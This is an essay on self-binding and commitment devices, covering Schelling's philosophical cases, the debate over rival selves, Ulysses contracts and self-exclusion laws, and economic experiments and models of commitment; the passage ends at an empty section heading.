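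According to an internal Meta document that the jury saw, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps. A company that trains its recommendation system on return visits would read this as strong evidence that children prefer Instagram. Kaley's lawyers offered it as evidence of what Meta had done to them. The figure is equally compatible with enjoyment, habit, craving and fear of being left out, and Meta could have learned more by asking the children whether they wished they used Instagram less.

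## Schelling's cases of people who bind themselves

People who wish they spent less time on their phones sometimes delete an app or ask a friend to change a password. This is self-binding, which means acting now to prevent a choice one expects to make later, or to make it less attractive. Thomas Schelling, known for his work on bargaining and nuclear strategy, collected examples of self-binding and tried some of the methods himself. For a time he allowed himself tobacco only after the evening meal. He reports in *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980) that the rule worked, but that he strained to justify smoking on Thanksgiving afternoon and on flights west across the Atlantic, and often ate a token sandwich on leaving the ski slopes so that it would count as the meal.

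Two years later, in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) defined the decisions he had in mind as those a person makes when his preferences differ from what they were beforehand. If he could have decided earlier, with no chance of changing his mind, he would have made a different choice from the one he knows he will make when the time comes.

A traveller who knows that he will want to watch a film tonight normally makes sure that his hotel room has a television. Another traveller, who knows that he will have the same desire, asks for a room without one so that he can't act on it. Schelling says he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

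In the cases that interested Schelling, a self that wants a cigarette and a self that wants never to smoke take turns in control of the same person, and at least one of them has strong views about what happens during the other's turn. Ordinary changes of mood are different. Someone who has just eaten breakfast can still order a sensible dinner, though he wants different food at each meal. His wants may compete for time or money, but he can divide these between them as a parent does between children. The smoker has no such overseeing self to divide things between the two.

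Present bias, the preference for immediate rewards, describes part of this, but Schelling doubted that it was the whole explanation. It could explain why a man scratches his hives, knowing that they will itch more almost at once, only if his discount rate were about 100 per cent a minute. And someone who resolves in December to run three miles before breakfast may just have forgotten how unpleasant it is to gasp for breath for half an hour, rather than be looking far ahead.

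### Ahab and other cases

Schelling's main example comes from an early sound film of *Moby Dick* that he saw when he was twelve. After the whale severs Captain Ahab's leg, the ship's blacksmith approaches with a red-hot iron to cauterise the stump. Three seamen hold Ahab while he begs them not to burn him, but the blacksmith burns him anyway. Ahab later shows no sign of regretting it or resenting the men.

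Schelling holds that Ahab knew what he was asking. Until the iron touched him, Ahab understood what an untreated wound would do, and he made his request in plain words. He wasn't flinching by reflex either. Of Feinberg's conditions for a voluntary choice, he clearly fails only those about strong emotion and time to think, and it is hard to see how anyone could face a hot iron without strong emotion.

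Modern anaesthetics have made Ahab's situation rare, so Schelling imagines a patient who is allergic to them. Before witnesses, she signs a request that the surgeons continue the operation however vehemently she later asks them to stop. He expects the surgeons to follow her signed request, because nobody could punish them until the operation was over, and by then the woman who signed would be back in control and grateful. He even imagines the surgeon telling her, truthfully or not, that the operation requires confining her head in a way that prevents her from speaking. But he also asks whether she should be able to change her mind once she discovers how much it hurts, since she signed before she could know.

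In Schelling's hardest case, the person changes his mind repeatedly. A patient pleads at night for someone to end his unbearable existence. At midday he is relieved that nobody took his gloomy thoughts seriously, and he explains them away. The next night he pleads again. He may be in agony at night and forget it by day. He may be so terrified of death that by day he suppresses what the nights are like. Or the night may be like a bad dream that he doesn't realise will end at dawn.

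Most of the cases are much less serious. Someone who wants to get up at six puts the alarm clock across the room, so that he has to leave his bed to turn it off. Schelling sorts the states in which people overturn their earlier decisions into seven rough groups:

| State | What happens to the person | Schelling's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | Something is missing, and he cannot picture the consequences | Refusing to get up; sitting in the winter woods, freezing and feeling no cold |
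| Overexcitement | Some things look too bright beside the rest | Sudden generosity after a success or a great relief |
| Passion | One value dominates all the others for a while | Joining the foreign legion; tearing up a will |
| Capture | An activity holds his attention | A late film, a novel, a mathematical puzzle |
| Phobia or panic | He cannot make himself do what he wants to have done | Diving off the high board; cutting off a thumb caught in a giant clam as the tide rises |
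| Appetite | He craves a substance | Tobacco, alcohol, chocolate |
| Failing to persevere | He puts off or abandons a programme | Daily exercise, piano practice, writing |

Schelling admits that he described these states in prejudiced language to make his audience think of easy cases. The man in the woods is an easy case, because even if nobody can make him jump about to keep warm, nobody should hesitate to ignore his order to go away. Appetite is less clear, because some people are nicer drunk than sober, and some attempts to give up cigarettes are so hopeless that it would be better to give in. Perseverance is no clearer. A person who bound himself to practise the piano might find it boring, but perseverance can also be very productive. When the critic George Steiner was speechless at how many books the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács had written, Lukács attributed them to house arrest.

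Even the case of the alarm clock is not simple. Most people side with the person who set it, because someone half asleep cannot appreciate what being late for work will be like. But the person who set it was not in a warm bed at the time. Schelling notices that he writes only when he is awake, so his writing leaves out the self that would rather stay in bed. Bystanders also have their own interests. Schelling would help keep a violent man sober even if he believed that the man's true self came out when he was drunk, because he wants the man's wife and children to be safe.

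### Taking sides with Ahab

Schelling at first thought of Ahab as a dramatic illustration of an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards. Then he began to wonder what the thanks would prove. If the sailors had burned some other man to save Ahab's life, Ahab's gratitude would not show that they had done right. The Ahab who gives thanks has kept his life and is no longer in pain, so he is a poor judge of what the Ahab who was burned went through.

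Schelling's confidence that he would want the hot iron was also suspect, because he could say so bravely when nobody was about to burn him. He imagines himself and Ahab waiting for it in adjoining rooms, and asks whether people who were ignoring his pleas for himself would still want his advice about Ahab. He also imagines a patient who has recovered, thanked everybody, and then learned that the other leg is infected. The patient might take back his thanks for fear that they would hear it as permission to do it again.

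Schelling tentatively concludes that he doesn't know whether an hour of extreme pain is more than life is worth. He compares the question with one that economists had long argued about, whether one person gets more out of a meal or a warm room than another does. Most of them believed that nobody can measure this. If the sailors had to burn Ahab to save Schelling's life, no calculation could establish whether Ahab and Schelling together had gained. Schelling says he is no better able to calculate this when he is the one who both suffers the burning and lives because of it.

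People still make such decisions because they have to. When Schelling looked at how he made his own, he found that he was "taking sides". Facing no pain himself, he sided with the Ahab who wanted to live. When he seriously tried to weigh the pain, he felt himself giving in to it, so for Ahab's sake he stopped trying.

In the case of the patient who asks for death at night, Schelling suspects that looking for signs of which request is authentic "may define the problem wrong", since both may be. He compares the patient's two selves to conjoined twins who live or die together but do not share pain, one of whom sleeps while the other is awake. On this view, the doctor has to deal fairly with two parties who need opposite things, which economists call a problem of distribution.

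A little algebra shows what changes. Let $D$ be the harm of keeping the night-time self alive against its will, and $L$ the harm of ending the daytime self's life against its will. If only one of them is authentic, and the doctor thinks the probability that it is the night-time self is $p$, she does less expected harm by refusing to help him die when

$$(1-p)\,L > p\,D.$$

If both selves are authentic, there is no probability $p$ to estimate. She might replace it with a weight $w$ for how much the night-time self's claim should count, and the formula would look the same. But more evidence about the patient, which could improve her estimate of $p$, would not settle $w$, because $w$ is a judgement about fairness. In either case she also needs a common scale for $L$ and $D$, which Schelling thinks she lacks.

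People's verdicts on this patient also depend on how he is described. Schelling found that people sided with life when he described a patient who strongly wanted to live at one time and just as strongly wanted to die at another. But many real patients can also be described as wanting to be dead and being horrified by dying. Described that way, the patient resembles Ahab, who could get lasting relief only through a short and terrible event, and the patient's plea to live begins to sound like Ahab's plea to be spared the iron.

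On the two-selves view, an observer who wants to infer a person's preferences from choices should not expect those choices to be consistent, because different selves make them at different times. The observer should also expect people to manoeuvre against themselves. People keep whisky, sleeping pills, televisions, guns or car keys out of the house, giving up things they could use well because they might also use them badly. Schelling claimed only that people behave as if they had rival selves, though the more he thought about it, the less sure he was that they did not literally have them. Gordon Winston and Howard Margolis, two other economists he cites, thought that there was a referee inside the person to decide between the selves.

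The comparison with two separate people can also mislead, because strangers don't share a future, whereas the man who begs for mercy will himself be dead or recovering tomorrow. Schelling would presumably reply that the man who recovers is biased about pain he no longer feels. When Schelling's wife gave birth after two hours on a sedative, someone told him that the drug doesn't reduce the pain but only stops the mother from remembering it, and he noticed that the prospect of pain no longer scared him.

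Schelling also moves too quickly from "no exact measure" to "taking sides". He acknowledges that people readily give a spare concert ticket to an enthusiast over someone who merely likes music. They seem to be roughly comparing how much each would enjoy it. If rough comparisons between strangers make sense, a sailor can reasonably believe that forty more years matter more to Ahab than an hour of agony, even if he can't say by how much. Schelling's argument is stronger when the stakes are closer, as they would be for a very old Ahab, or for the patient whose nights and days are equally long.

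### Elster's planner and Cowen's impulsive self

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster thought that one could often tell which self to support, because typically only one of them plans. The self that wants to stop drinking anticipates what the other will do and takes precautions, while the self that wants to drink relies on short-term deception. *Self-Constraint Versus Self-Liberation* (Cowen, 1991) quotes the passage that makes this contrast. Schelling reports that Elster took this asymmetry as a basis for choosing the authentic self.

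One of Schelling's invented cases supports Elster. A machine hurts a man severely for five minutes, and will go on for another 25 unless he hits a button. If he hits it, the same thing happens the next day and every day after that, until he lets the machine run for the full 30 minutes. Schelling suspects that many people would hit the button every day forever. He would thank a friend who disconnected the button, and he hopes that he would disconnect it himself. The comparison he thought impossible for Ahab is easy here, because both options involve the same kind of pain. The planner who would disconnect the button is right, because after six days of hitting it the man has suffered the 30 minutes he was trying to avoid and still faces the machine the next day.

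A story from Schelling's childhood supports the opposite view. He learned from a film about Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition that Byrd had toughened himself as a boy by going out in the cold in shirtsleeves, so he resolved to sleep with one blanket too few. Every night, while still warm, he took the blanket off the bed. Later he woke up, too cold to fetch it, and cursed the warm boy who had removed it. By the next bedtime he was warm again and dreaming of Antarctica. The warm boy made a plan that only the cold boy suffered from. If planning made a self authentic, the warm boy would have been the real Schelling, but the adult Schelling still didn't know whether either boy would have benefited.

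Cowen, an American economist, disputes Elster's premise that only one side of a person plans. He calls the two sides the "rule-oriented" and the "impulsive" self, to avoid prejudging which is better, and argues that the impulsive self can also use strategy. During the Second World War, the sociologist Robert Merton studied people who pledged money for war bonds after hearing radio appeals. Some telephoned at once because they wanted to commit themselves before they had second thoughts. Cowen also imagines a drinker who plans a weekend camping trip without alcohol. Before the trip, his impulsive side accepts work projects that require him to be on call at weekends, so that he would have too much to lose by going. A smoker who always sits in the non-smoking part of a restaurant can take deeper puffs once he is outside.

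Elster could reply to the war-bond story that anyone who telephones to bind himself is the planner, whatever his mood. But the test would then favour a burst of patriotism over sober second thoughts the next morning, and Schelling lists patriotism among the passions that people later regret. The reply therefore saves the test only by making it support the kind of choice it was meant to discount. The camping story is weaker evidence for Cowen. A man who accepts weekend work may just want the work, and calling this a tactic of his impulsive self assumes what Cowen needs to show.

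Cowen also argues that the rule-oriented self can be too strong, and this argument does not depend on whether impulsive selves can plan. His example is Immanuel Kant, who ordered his servant to wake him at five every morning and never let him sleep longer, however much he pleaded. Kant boasted that in thirty years the man had never had to wake him twice. On his daily walk, Kant took care not to perspire or breathe through his mouth. His biographer thought a "painful anxiety" about rules had finally mastered him. Cowen adds that much of the fun people have comes from their impulses, and that suppressing an urge may only make it appear in another form, as with a person who stopped scratching his face and then developed a facial tic.

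Rule-following people can also choose an addiction deliberately. Cowen cites research from the 1980s on North Yemen, where nearly 80 per cent of people regularly chewed qat, a mildly euphoric leaf, and most heavy users were content to continue. He thinks new pleasures would do more to reduce the habit than more willpower. He says he offers argument and anecdote rather than a survey of the psychology, and he accepts that people who abuse alcohol or hard drugs may well need the rule-oriented self to win. His examples still show that a win for the rule-oriented self is not always good for the person.

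In *Value-deflationist self-control*, the philosopher Polaris Koi (2026) gives a different reason not to identify a person with the part of him that exercises control. Koi defines self-control as bringing one's behaviour into line with an intention when another motive competes with it. The person need not think that the intention is the best one. Koi describes a professional athlete who has concluded that she ought to retire because of her injuries, and can afford to. She keeps training anyway, which takes more self-control than ever now that it hurts. An observer who identified her with her disciplined side would conclude that she wanted to stay in the sport.

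### Why nobody can contract with himself

Courts give very little help to a person who wants to hold himself to an earlier decision. Schelling found this odd, since lawyers treat the power to bind oneself as part of freedom. A person who can make enforceable promises can borrow money, hire staff and persuade others to rely on him. But a legally binding promise needs a recipient, who can always release the person who made it. If a man promises himself never to smoke, he can release himself whenever he wants a cigarette. Schelling called this kind of promise a vow, a term he took from the legal scholar Charles Fried, and no court will enforce it.

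In America in 1982, a man could not authorise the managers of a weight-loss camp to keep him there when he asked to leave. He could agree to pay them only if they succeeded in keeping him, but he could not sue them if they let him go. He also could not write a will that he was unable to change. Dr Jekyll could ask someone to lock him up, but that person had to open the door when Mr Hyde asked to be let out. A man could bind himself by joining the army, because the army has its own interest in holding a recruit to his enlistment.

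People therefore improvise. They take drugs that make alcohol nauseating, have their jaws wired shut, or tie a loose tooth to a doorknob and slam the door. A commitment device of this sort needs no judge. What interested Schelling was whether the state should offer something stronger, and he imagined several forms that it might take:

- a permanent search warrant, under which police could enter his home at any time and confiscate his cigarettes
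- voluntary house arrest, in a home without television, alcohol or tobacco
- a category of "voluntary outlaws", people who have irreversibly chosen that nobody may serve them a drink
- contracts from which one cannot release the other party, so that a clinic could hold a man in a cell until he had gone thirty days without smoking, with an inspector to check that he was screaming only for cigarettes

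In the 1980 essay, Schelling had also imagined someone swearing to a resolution before the town clerk and posting a reward for evidence that he had broken it. A lender will pursue a businessman who fails to repay a loan, but nobody has a reason to check whether a man has done the twenty push-ups he vowed to do before breakfast. Paying informers would give them a reason, but it would also make the vow resemble criminal law, which Schelling saw as a drawback.

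Schelling also had more serious doubts. The wrong self might bind the other first: a law that let Jekyll bar Hyde from buying drink could also let Hyde oblige Jekyll to keep the potion in the house, unless a judge decided in advance which of them was respectable. Circumstances also change. A man who has arranged to forfeit money if anyone sees him smoking may learn that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke, or that he belongs to a group whom tobacco does not harm. He would then want to escape an arrangement he had designed to be inescapable. Finally, some people would make vows to show off, just as Schelling suspected that youngsters got tattoos because they couldn't remove them.

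Schelling thought the strongest objection to binding vows was that other people would demand them. He mentions a Los Angeles judge who offered a mother convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of six months in jail if she agreed to be sterilised. She could refuse without losing anything only if the judge would have given her six months anyway, and Schelling doubted that. Like Nozick's slave owner, the judge could present a threat as an offer by choosing the baseline. People could also face pressure without a judge. If couples applying for a marriage licence could permanently give up the right to divorce, refusing would look like an admission of doubt, and nobody could tell which of those who signed had wanted to.

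Schelling ended without a firm recommendation. He thought some cautious experiments were worth trying, and felt the dangers were smallest when the government did not do the enforcing. He expected that reaching a reasonable legal philosophy would take years or generations.

### Self-binding laws today

By 1982 lawyers were discussing an experiment in which a patient with a mental illness would, while well, authorise her psychiatrist to commit her to hospital during a later episode, even if she refused at the time. People now call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who wanted to hear the Sirens and had his crew tie him to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begged to be released. Rebecca Dresser published a long analysis of the idea in 1982. Schelling concluded from it that such an arrangement might suit these patients well and still conflict with constitutional principles that protect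 everyone else.

The Netherlands has gone furthest, recognising "self-binding directives" in law since 2008. Under the mental health statute that took effect in 2020, a patient can describe in advance the circumstances in which she wants treatment, and doctors can then treat her over her objections if a court authorises it. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed comments from 565 people in Britain with bipolar disorder and found that 82 per cent endorsed such directives, mostly because their thinking became distorted when they were ill. There is less evidence about what binding directives achieve. A review by Mark de Jong and colleagues (2016) found that advance statements cut compulsory admissions by about 23 per cent in randomised trials, but those statements mostly recorded patients' wishes without binding anybody.

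England and Wales have chosen a milder version. Section 44 of the Mental Health Act 2025 defines an "advance choice document" as a written statement of a person's decisions, wishes or feelings about a future admission, detention or treatment. The person must have capacity (the legal ability to make the decision in question) when making the document, and it applies if they have lost that capacity by the time the matter arises. Health bodies will have to provide information about these documents, arrange help for people where they think it appropriate, and bear in mind the particular benefits of writing one within a year of leaving hospital.

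This falls short of a Ulysses contract. According to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026), clinicians must consider the documents, but patients do not get a statutory right to make one, although a parliamentary committee had recommended that right. *The Mental Health Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Hill Dickinson, notes that a valid advance decision about treatment for a physical illness binds doctors, while similar decisions about psychiatric treatment have lacked statutory force for patients under the Mental Health Act 1983.

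The new duties had not begun by the summer of 2026 either. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* lists the provisions that came into force that February, which do not include section 44, and the site gives no timetable for the other changes. Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Act 2025* reproduces an answer from April in which a health minister promised a formal public consultation in early 2027 as part of the work on the code of practice. In *The Mental Health Act 2025* (2026), NHS Providers expects the whole Act to take eight to ten years to phase in. RCNi's *How will the new Mental Health Act affect healthcare?* reports that some services are already introducing the documents.

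Hong Kong gives advance refusals more force, but again they do not bind a patient who can still decide. Since 31 July 2026, adults there have been able to refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance. The refusal takes effect only if the person has lost mental capacity and is terminally ill, irreversibly unconscious or in a similar end-stage condition (Mondaq, *Advance Decision On Life-sustaining Treatment Ordinance Takes Effect*, 2026). Doctors must then follow a valid directive even if the family disagrees. The person can revoke it at any time before losing capacity, even verbally or by crossing it out (The Standard, *New end-of-life care law to recognize patients' treatment refusals from July 31*, 2026).

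English and Hong Kong law avoid Schelling's problem by making the patient's capacity the test. A patient can overrule her earlier written instructions only while she has capacity, so nobody needs to decide which of two competent selves is the real one. Under that rule Ahab's plea would stand, because Schelling describes him as competent when he made it, though an English court might find that he lacked capacity. In *Re MB* (1997), a pregnant woman agreed to a Caesarean section that her baby urgently needed but panicked each time at the anaesthetist's needle. The Court of Appeal held that her fear had temporarily deprived her of capacity, so the doctors could go ahead. This allowed the operation she had agreed to, but the court based its decision on her incapacity during the panic, not on her earlier consent.

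Gamblers can bind themselves more tightly. Since 2020 every online gambling company with a British licence has had to join GAMSTOP, a free scheme that lets people exclude themselves for six months, a year or five years, with no way to cancel before the period ends. This is close to Schelling's voluntary outlaws, except that the companies have the duty and the gambler commits no offence by trying to bet.

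Missouri was stricter when it started a register in 1996 for gamblers who wanted to ban themselves from casinos. The ban was for life, and the police could charge people on the register with trespass if they entered a casino. Sarah Nelson and colleagues (2010) interviewed 113 people four to ten years after they had signed. Most were gambling less and had fewer problems, but half of those who had tried to get back into a Missouri casino had succeeded. The researchers attributed the benefit more to signing up than to enforcement. They had no comparison group, so they could not rule out that people who sign such a register were about to cut down anyway.

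Three American states, Washington, Virginia and Utah, have passed laws that let people bar themselves from buying guns from dealers by joining a list. The lists are for people who fear they may become suicidal. Fredrick Vars, the law professor who proposed the idea, and his colleagues (2017) asked 200 psychiatric patients in Alabama whether they would join one, and 46 per cent said yes. Few people have signed up, so any effect on suicides is very hard to measure.

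Anyone on these lists can come off, but only after a delay. Under Washington's original law, a person had to wait at least seven days after signing, and in Virginia a name stays on the list for 21 days after the person asks to remove it. Schelling had described a private version of this in his 1980 essay. Some smokers allow themselves a cigarette only after giving themselves several hours' notice, and they almost always withdraw the notice before the time is up. A delay gives the self that signed a chance to return and cancel the request. It also answers the worry about changed circumstances, since someone with a lasting reason to want a gun can wait. For the same reason, it does not protect a person whose despair outlasts the delay.

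## Whether a commitment shows what a person really wants

A gambler who joins a self-exclusion list in March and tries to place a bet in June has made two choices that conflict. Many people would say that joining the list shows what he really wants. Their argument goes like this:

1. A person who gives something up to remove an option does not want that option.
2. People make commitments calmly and in advance, but lapse under temptation.
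3. A calm choice made in advance is better evidence of a person's values than one made under temptation.
4. So if a commitment conflicts with a later lapse, the commitment reveals the person's values.

If the calm choice is better evidence of what a person values, an observer can count the smoker's payment on Sunday and ignore the packet he buys on Monday. Schelling, who refused to call either the Sunday self or the Monday self authentic, would have rejected this claim. Economists have since offered commitments to thousands of people, and the results raise doubts about why people commit and how well they understand what they are agreeing to.

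### Four experiments

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes an experiment with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The bank offered randomly chosen clients an account that locked up their savings until a date or a target sum that they set themselves. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account. Most of those who opened one also bought a locked money box. Only the bank had a key, although anyone could have broken the box open.

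The same bank later offered smokers a stricter contract, which Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) designed. Bank employees approached people smoking in the street and invited them to open an account with at least 50 pesos, about a dollar. For six months the smokers could deposit money but not withdraw it, and the bank sent someone to most of them each week to collect deposits. Then the smokers took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity.

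In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) gave each of 913 people in poor areas of Mindanao a savings plan and an ordinary account containing 100 pesos. Half of them, chosen at random, could also sign up to make a fixed deposit every week or two and to pay a penalty of their own choosing if they stopped.

The fourth experiment, reported in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022), offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym often enough over the next four weeks. Anyone who chose the conditional payment risked losing the $80 and gained only a stronger reason to go.

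| Experiment | Took the commitment | Effect on behaviour | Signers who fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues | 28% | Savings up by 411 pesos after a year, averaged over everyone offered the account | Half never added to their first deposit |
| Giné and colleagues | 11% | Smokers offered the contract were 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to have quit after a year | 66% failed the six-month test |
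| John | 27% | Savings up by 429 pesos at the goal date, averaged over everyone offered the account | 55% defaulted |
| Carrera and colleagues, 12 visits | 49% | 3.5 more visits among those who wanted the contract and got it | 35% missed the target |

The offers changed what people did, so at least some people who signed were probably right to think that a commitment would help them. The smoking result is especially good evidence, because the bank gave little warning of the one-year test and nobody's money depended on it. The saving result is weaker. The increase of 411 pesos, about $8, was more than 80 per cent of what clients had in the bank beforehand, but the estimate is imprecise. The average gain could easily be due to chance when the comparison is with clients who received a visit encouraging them to save but no offer of the new account.

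### Other reasons to sign

Ashraf and her colleagues had asked their clients beforehand whether they would rather have 200 pesos now or 300 in a month, and whether they would rather have 200 in six months or 300 in seven. About 27 per cent were more patient in the later choice, which suggests time inconsistency. Women who answered this way were about 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account, while the difference among men was small enough to be due to chance. Some of these women presumably opened it because they expected to be tempted, as the argument assumes.

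However, a woman may also lock up her savings because she expects someone else to spend them. Ashraf and colleagues considered this explanation and found that single women were, if anything, more likely than married women to open the account. But single women in the Philippines usually live with relatives, who may also ask for money. Supporting this explanation, Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that among married women with little say at home, those offered the account spent 1,457 pesos more on things like sewing machines and kitchen appliances. A wife who locks up money for a sewing machine may be protecting it from her husband, so her commitment doesn't necessarily show that she struggles with temptation herself.

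People may also sign because someone asked them to. The bank employee who recruited a smoker on the street may have come back every week to collect the smoker's deposit, and Giné and colleagues treat this possible social pressure as part of the commitment. They also disclose that Karlan was president of stickK, which offers commitment contracts online, and that Zinman was on its research advisory board.

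Carrera and colleagues tested for motives like these. They offered the same people contracts for going to the gym more and contracts for going less. Under one of the contracts for going less, for example, a member would receive $80 only if they went fewer than 12 times. About three in ten members chose contracts for going less. Nearly half of those who signed up to go at least a given number of times also signed up to go fewer times than that.

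No single aim explains why someone would take both contracts. A woman who wants help to exercise more has a reason to risk $80 on going at least 12 times, but a contract that costs her $80 for reaching 12 visits works against that aim. Simple confusion doesn't explain it either. Members who expected to make many visits thought they were more likely to succeed under the contract for more visits and less likely to succeed under the contract for fewer, so they evidently understood the difference. Leaving out people who failed attention and comprehension checks hardly changed the results.

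Carrera and her colleagues suggest that people misjudge the value of complicated contracts, or like to say yes to offers. Even unbiased errors can seriously mislead an observer when few people want what is offered. Suppose 5 people in 100 would benefit from a contract, and everyone has a 10 per cent chance of choosing wrongly. On average, 4.5 of the 5 will sign, but so will 9.5 of the other 95. The observer will conclude that 14 people want to bind themselves, when about two-thirds of them signed by mistake.

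Researchers have often overlooked the possibility that people accept commitments for reasons such as confusion or a wish to please the experimenter. In 2020 Carrera and her colleagues found 33 studies of how many people accept commitments. Only 17 mentioned such explanations, and only eight discussed them in depth. In most of the 33, people could not commit themselves in the opposite direction, so nobody knows how many would have done so.

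Half the members who signed up for more visits did not also sign up for fewer, so these people may at least have wanted to go more often. To check, Carrera and her colleagues measured the wish to exercise more in another way. A woman who expects to visit the gym eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she would pay $10, the other $2 suggests that she values the incentive to go more often. Even on a cautious estimate, members would pay an average of $1.20 above their expected earnings for each extra dollar per visit, so many of them evidently wanted to change their behaviour. But those who would pay the most were barely more likely than others to sign a contract, even after excluding people who signed up for both more and fewer visits.

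### How well people understand their commitments

A smoker who signs a commitment contract in the street after a short sales pitch may not have thought about his choice any longer than a smoker buying cigarettes at a tobacconist's. He may not be craving a cigarette when he signs, but he has to predict what he will do when he craves one. In John's savings experiment, more than half of the defaults came immediately after people opened the account, and most people either stopped at once or completed their plan. If bad luck such as illness or lost wages had caused the defaults, we would expect them to be spread across the months of saving. John concludes that many people had chosen penalties too small to change their behaviour.

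The smoker with a $\beta$ of 0.5, for whom smoking on Monday is worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1, could easily make this mistake. Suppose he thinks his $\beta$ is 0.6. He then expects smoking to be worth 6 − 0.6 × 10 = 0 and concludes even a tiny fine will stop him, so he agrees to pay 1 unit on Tuesday if he smokes. On Monday, the fine counts for only 0.5 and smoking is still worth 0.5, so he smokes and then pays the fine. A fine of more than 2 would have stopped him.

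This suggests that people who know themselves well should be choosier about commitments, and John found some evidence that they are. She estimated self-awareness by combining people's answers about money now and later with what they said about temptation. Among people with the same degree of time inconsistency, the more self-aware were less likely to sign a contract. When they did sign, they chose larger penalties and defaulted less often. Carrera and her colleagues found something similar when they told some gym members their past attendance and warned them that members tend to overestimate their future visits. These members were 8 percentage points less likely to take up contracts for more visits, but they were willing to pay more for a push to exercise.

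Refusing a commitment can therefore be as hard to interpret as signing one. A woman who knows that she is lazy and that her son is often ill may want to exercise more and still refuse to stake $80 on making 12 gym visits, because a bad fortnight would cost her the money. In one simple version of the model Carrera and colleagues use, anyone who believes that her $\beta$ is at least 0.8 should refuse every commitment if there is at least a one-in-five chance that going to the gym will not be worthwhile.

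People who break a commitment may still have wanted it. Giné and colleagues suggest that some smokers may have expected to fail but used the contract to make a serious attempt, which could help them quit later. John warns against treating completion as a measure of welfare, because people may benefit from trying. But the two-thirds of smokers who failed the test had made fewer and smaller deposits than those who passed, which is consistent with either caution or a half-hearted wish to stop.

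Some later choices support the original commitment. By the end of the savings experiment's first year, 110 accounts had reached their target date. The owners could have withdrawn their money, but 109 of the 110 left it in the locked account, and some gave up a higher interest rate by doing so. For owners with substantial balances, this is better evidence of what they wanted than their decision to sign up, because by then they knew what it was like to have their savings locked up. Owners with only the opening 100 pesos may not have bothered to visit the bank.

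Experience can also count against a commitment. If a man signs a contract to run before breakfast and stops after a week, he may have given in to laziness, or he may have learned that the benefits aren't worth the effort. Whether signing or stopping is better evidence of what he wants depends on which happened, and the contract doesn't show that.

Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who signed up for 12 visits lost the equivalent of $18.69 on average, a figure that a critic of commitment contracts might use against the claim that people commit in their own interest. The calculation uses people's long-run preferences as the standard, which the researchers call common but "not uncontroversial". Because it assumes that present bias is an error, it can't be used to show that calm preferences deserve more weight. The finding that people sign contracts in both directions doesn't depend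 on this assumption.

### Avoiding the effort of resisting

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave a different explanation of why people remove options in "Temptation and Self-Control" (2001). In their model, a person may pay to avoid a temptation that he would have resisted, because resisting it is unpleasant. They describe how much he values a menu $A$ by the formula

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y).$$

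Here $u(x)$ is how much he would value option $x$ if it were the only thing on the menu, and $v(x)$ is how tempting it is. He picks the option with the highest total of $u$ and $v$. The last term is the temptation of the most tempting option on the menu, whether or not he picks it. If he picks $x$, the effort of self-control lowers the menu's value to him by the difference between that highest temptation and $v(x)$.

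Suppose abstaining has a $u$ of 10 and a $v$ of 0, and smoking has a $u$ of 4. The value of each menu then depends on how tempting a cigarette is:

| Menu | Weak temptation: $v$ of smoking is 3 | Strong temptation: $v$ of smoking is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Only abstaining | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 |
| Abstaining or smoking | 10 + 0 − 3 = 7; he abstains | 4 + 8 − 8 = 4; he smokes |
| Only smoking | 4 + 3 − 3 = 4 | 4 + 8 − 8 = 4 |

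If the temptation is weak, he abstains even with cigarettes in the house, but he would give up as much as 3 units to have them removed. An observer who saw him pay his neighbour might wrongly conclude that he would otherwise have smoked. If the temptation is strong, he would smoke, and removing the cigarettes is worth 6 units to him.

His choices are consistent in either case. On Sunday he chooses between menus, and on Monday he chooses from whichever menu he has. The same $u$ and $v$ explain both choices, so there is no need to assume a second self that takes over on Monday. In ordinary economic theory, adding an option cannot make a menu worse, because people can ignore it. Gul and Pesendorfer replace this with a weaker rule: if someone likes menu $A$ at least as much as menu $B$, he ranks the combined menu no higher than $A$ and no lower than $B$.

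Under this rule, removing an option does reveal something about it. If the smoker would pay to reduce the menu "abstain or smoke" to "abstain only", he must also prefer "abstain only" to "smoke only". Otherwise the combined menu would be at least as good as "abstain only", and he would not pay for the change. But many ordinary people break the rule. A woman who doesn't know whether she will want fish or chicken tomorrow prefers a restaurant that serves both to one that serves only fish or only chicken. If she also worries that the pudding menu will tempt her, her choice of restaurant reflects both that worry and her uncertainty, and the formula cannot represent the uncertainty.

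Séverine Toussaert tested Gul and Pesendorfer's model in "Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices" (2018). Her participants did a tedious task and could be tempted to read a story instead. Between a quarter and a third ranked the menus as the model predicts for people who find resistance costly. When some of them had to work with the story available, nearly all resisted it, as they had expected to. This is hard to explain by present bias alone, which would give someone who is sure of resisting no reason to remove the story. In a later study by Toussaert, cited by Carrera and colleagues, only a third of participants made choices fully consistent with any model of time inconsistency or costly self-control, so Gul and Pesendorfer's model seems to fit some people well but many poorly.

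Even when the model fits someone perfectly, it doesn't establish what he really wants. The smoker on Monday acts on the sum of $u$ and $v$. The natural reading, that $u$ is his values and $v$ is a temptation, gives priority to how he would rank the options if he had to commit himself in advance, and the original argument was supposed to justify that priority. Gul and Pesendorfer can accept this limit, since they want economics only to describe choices.

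### When an observer may call one option better

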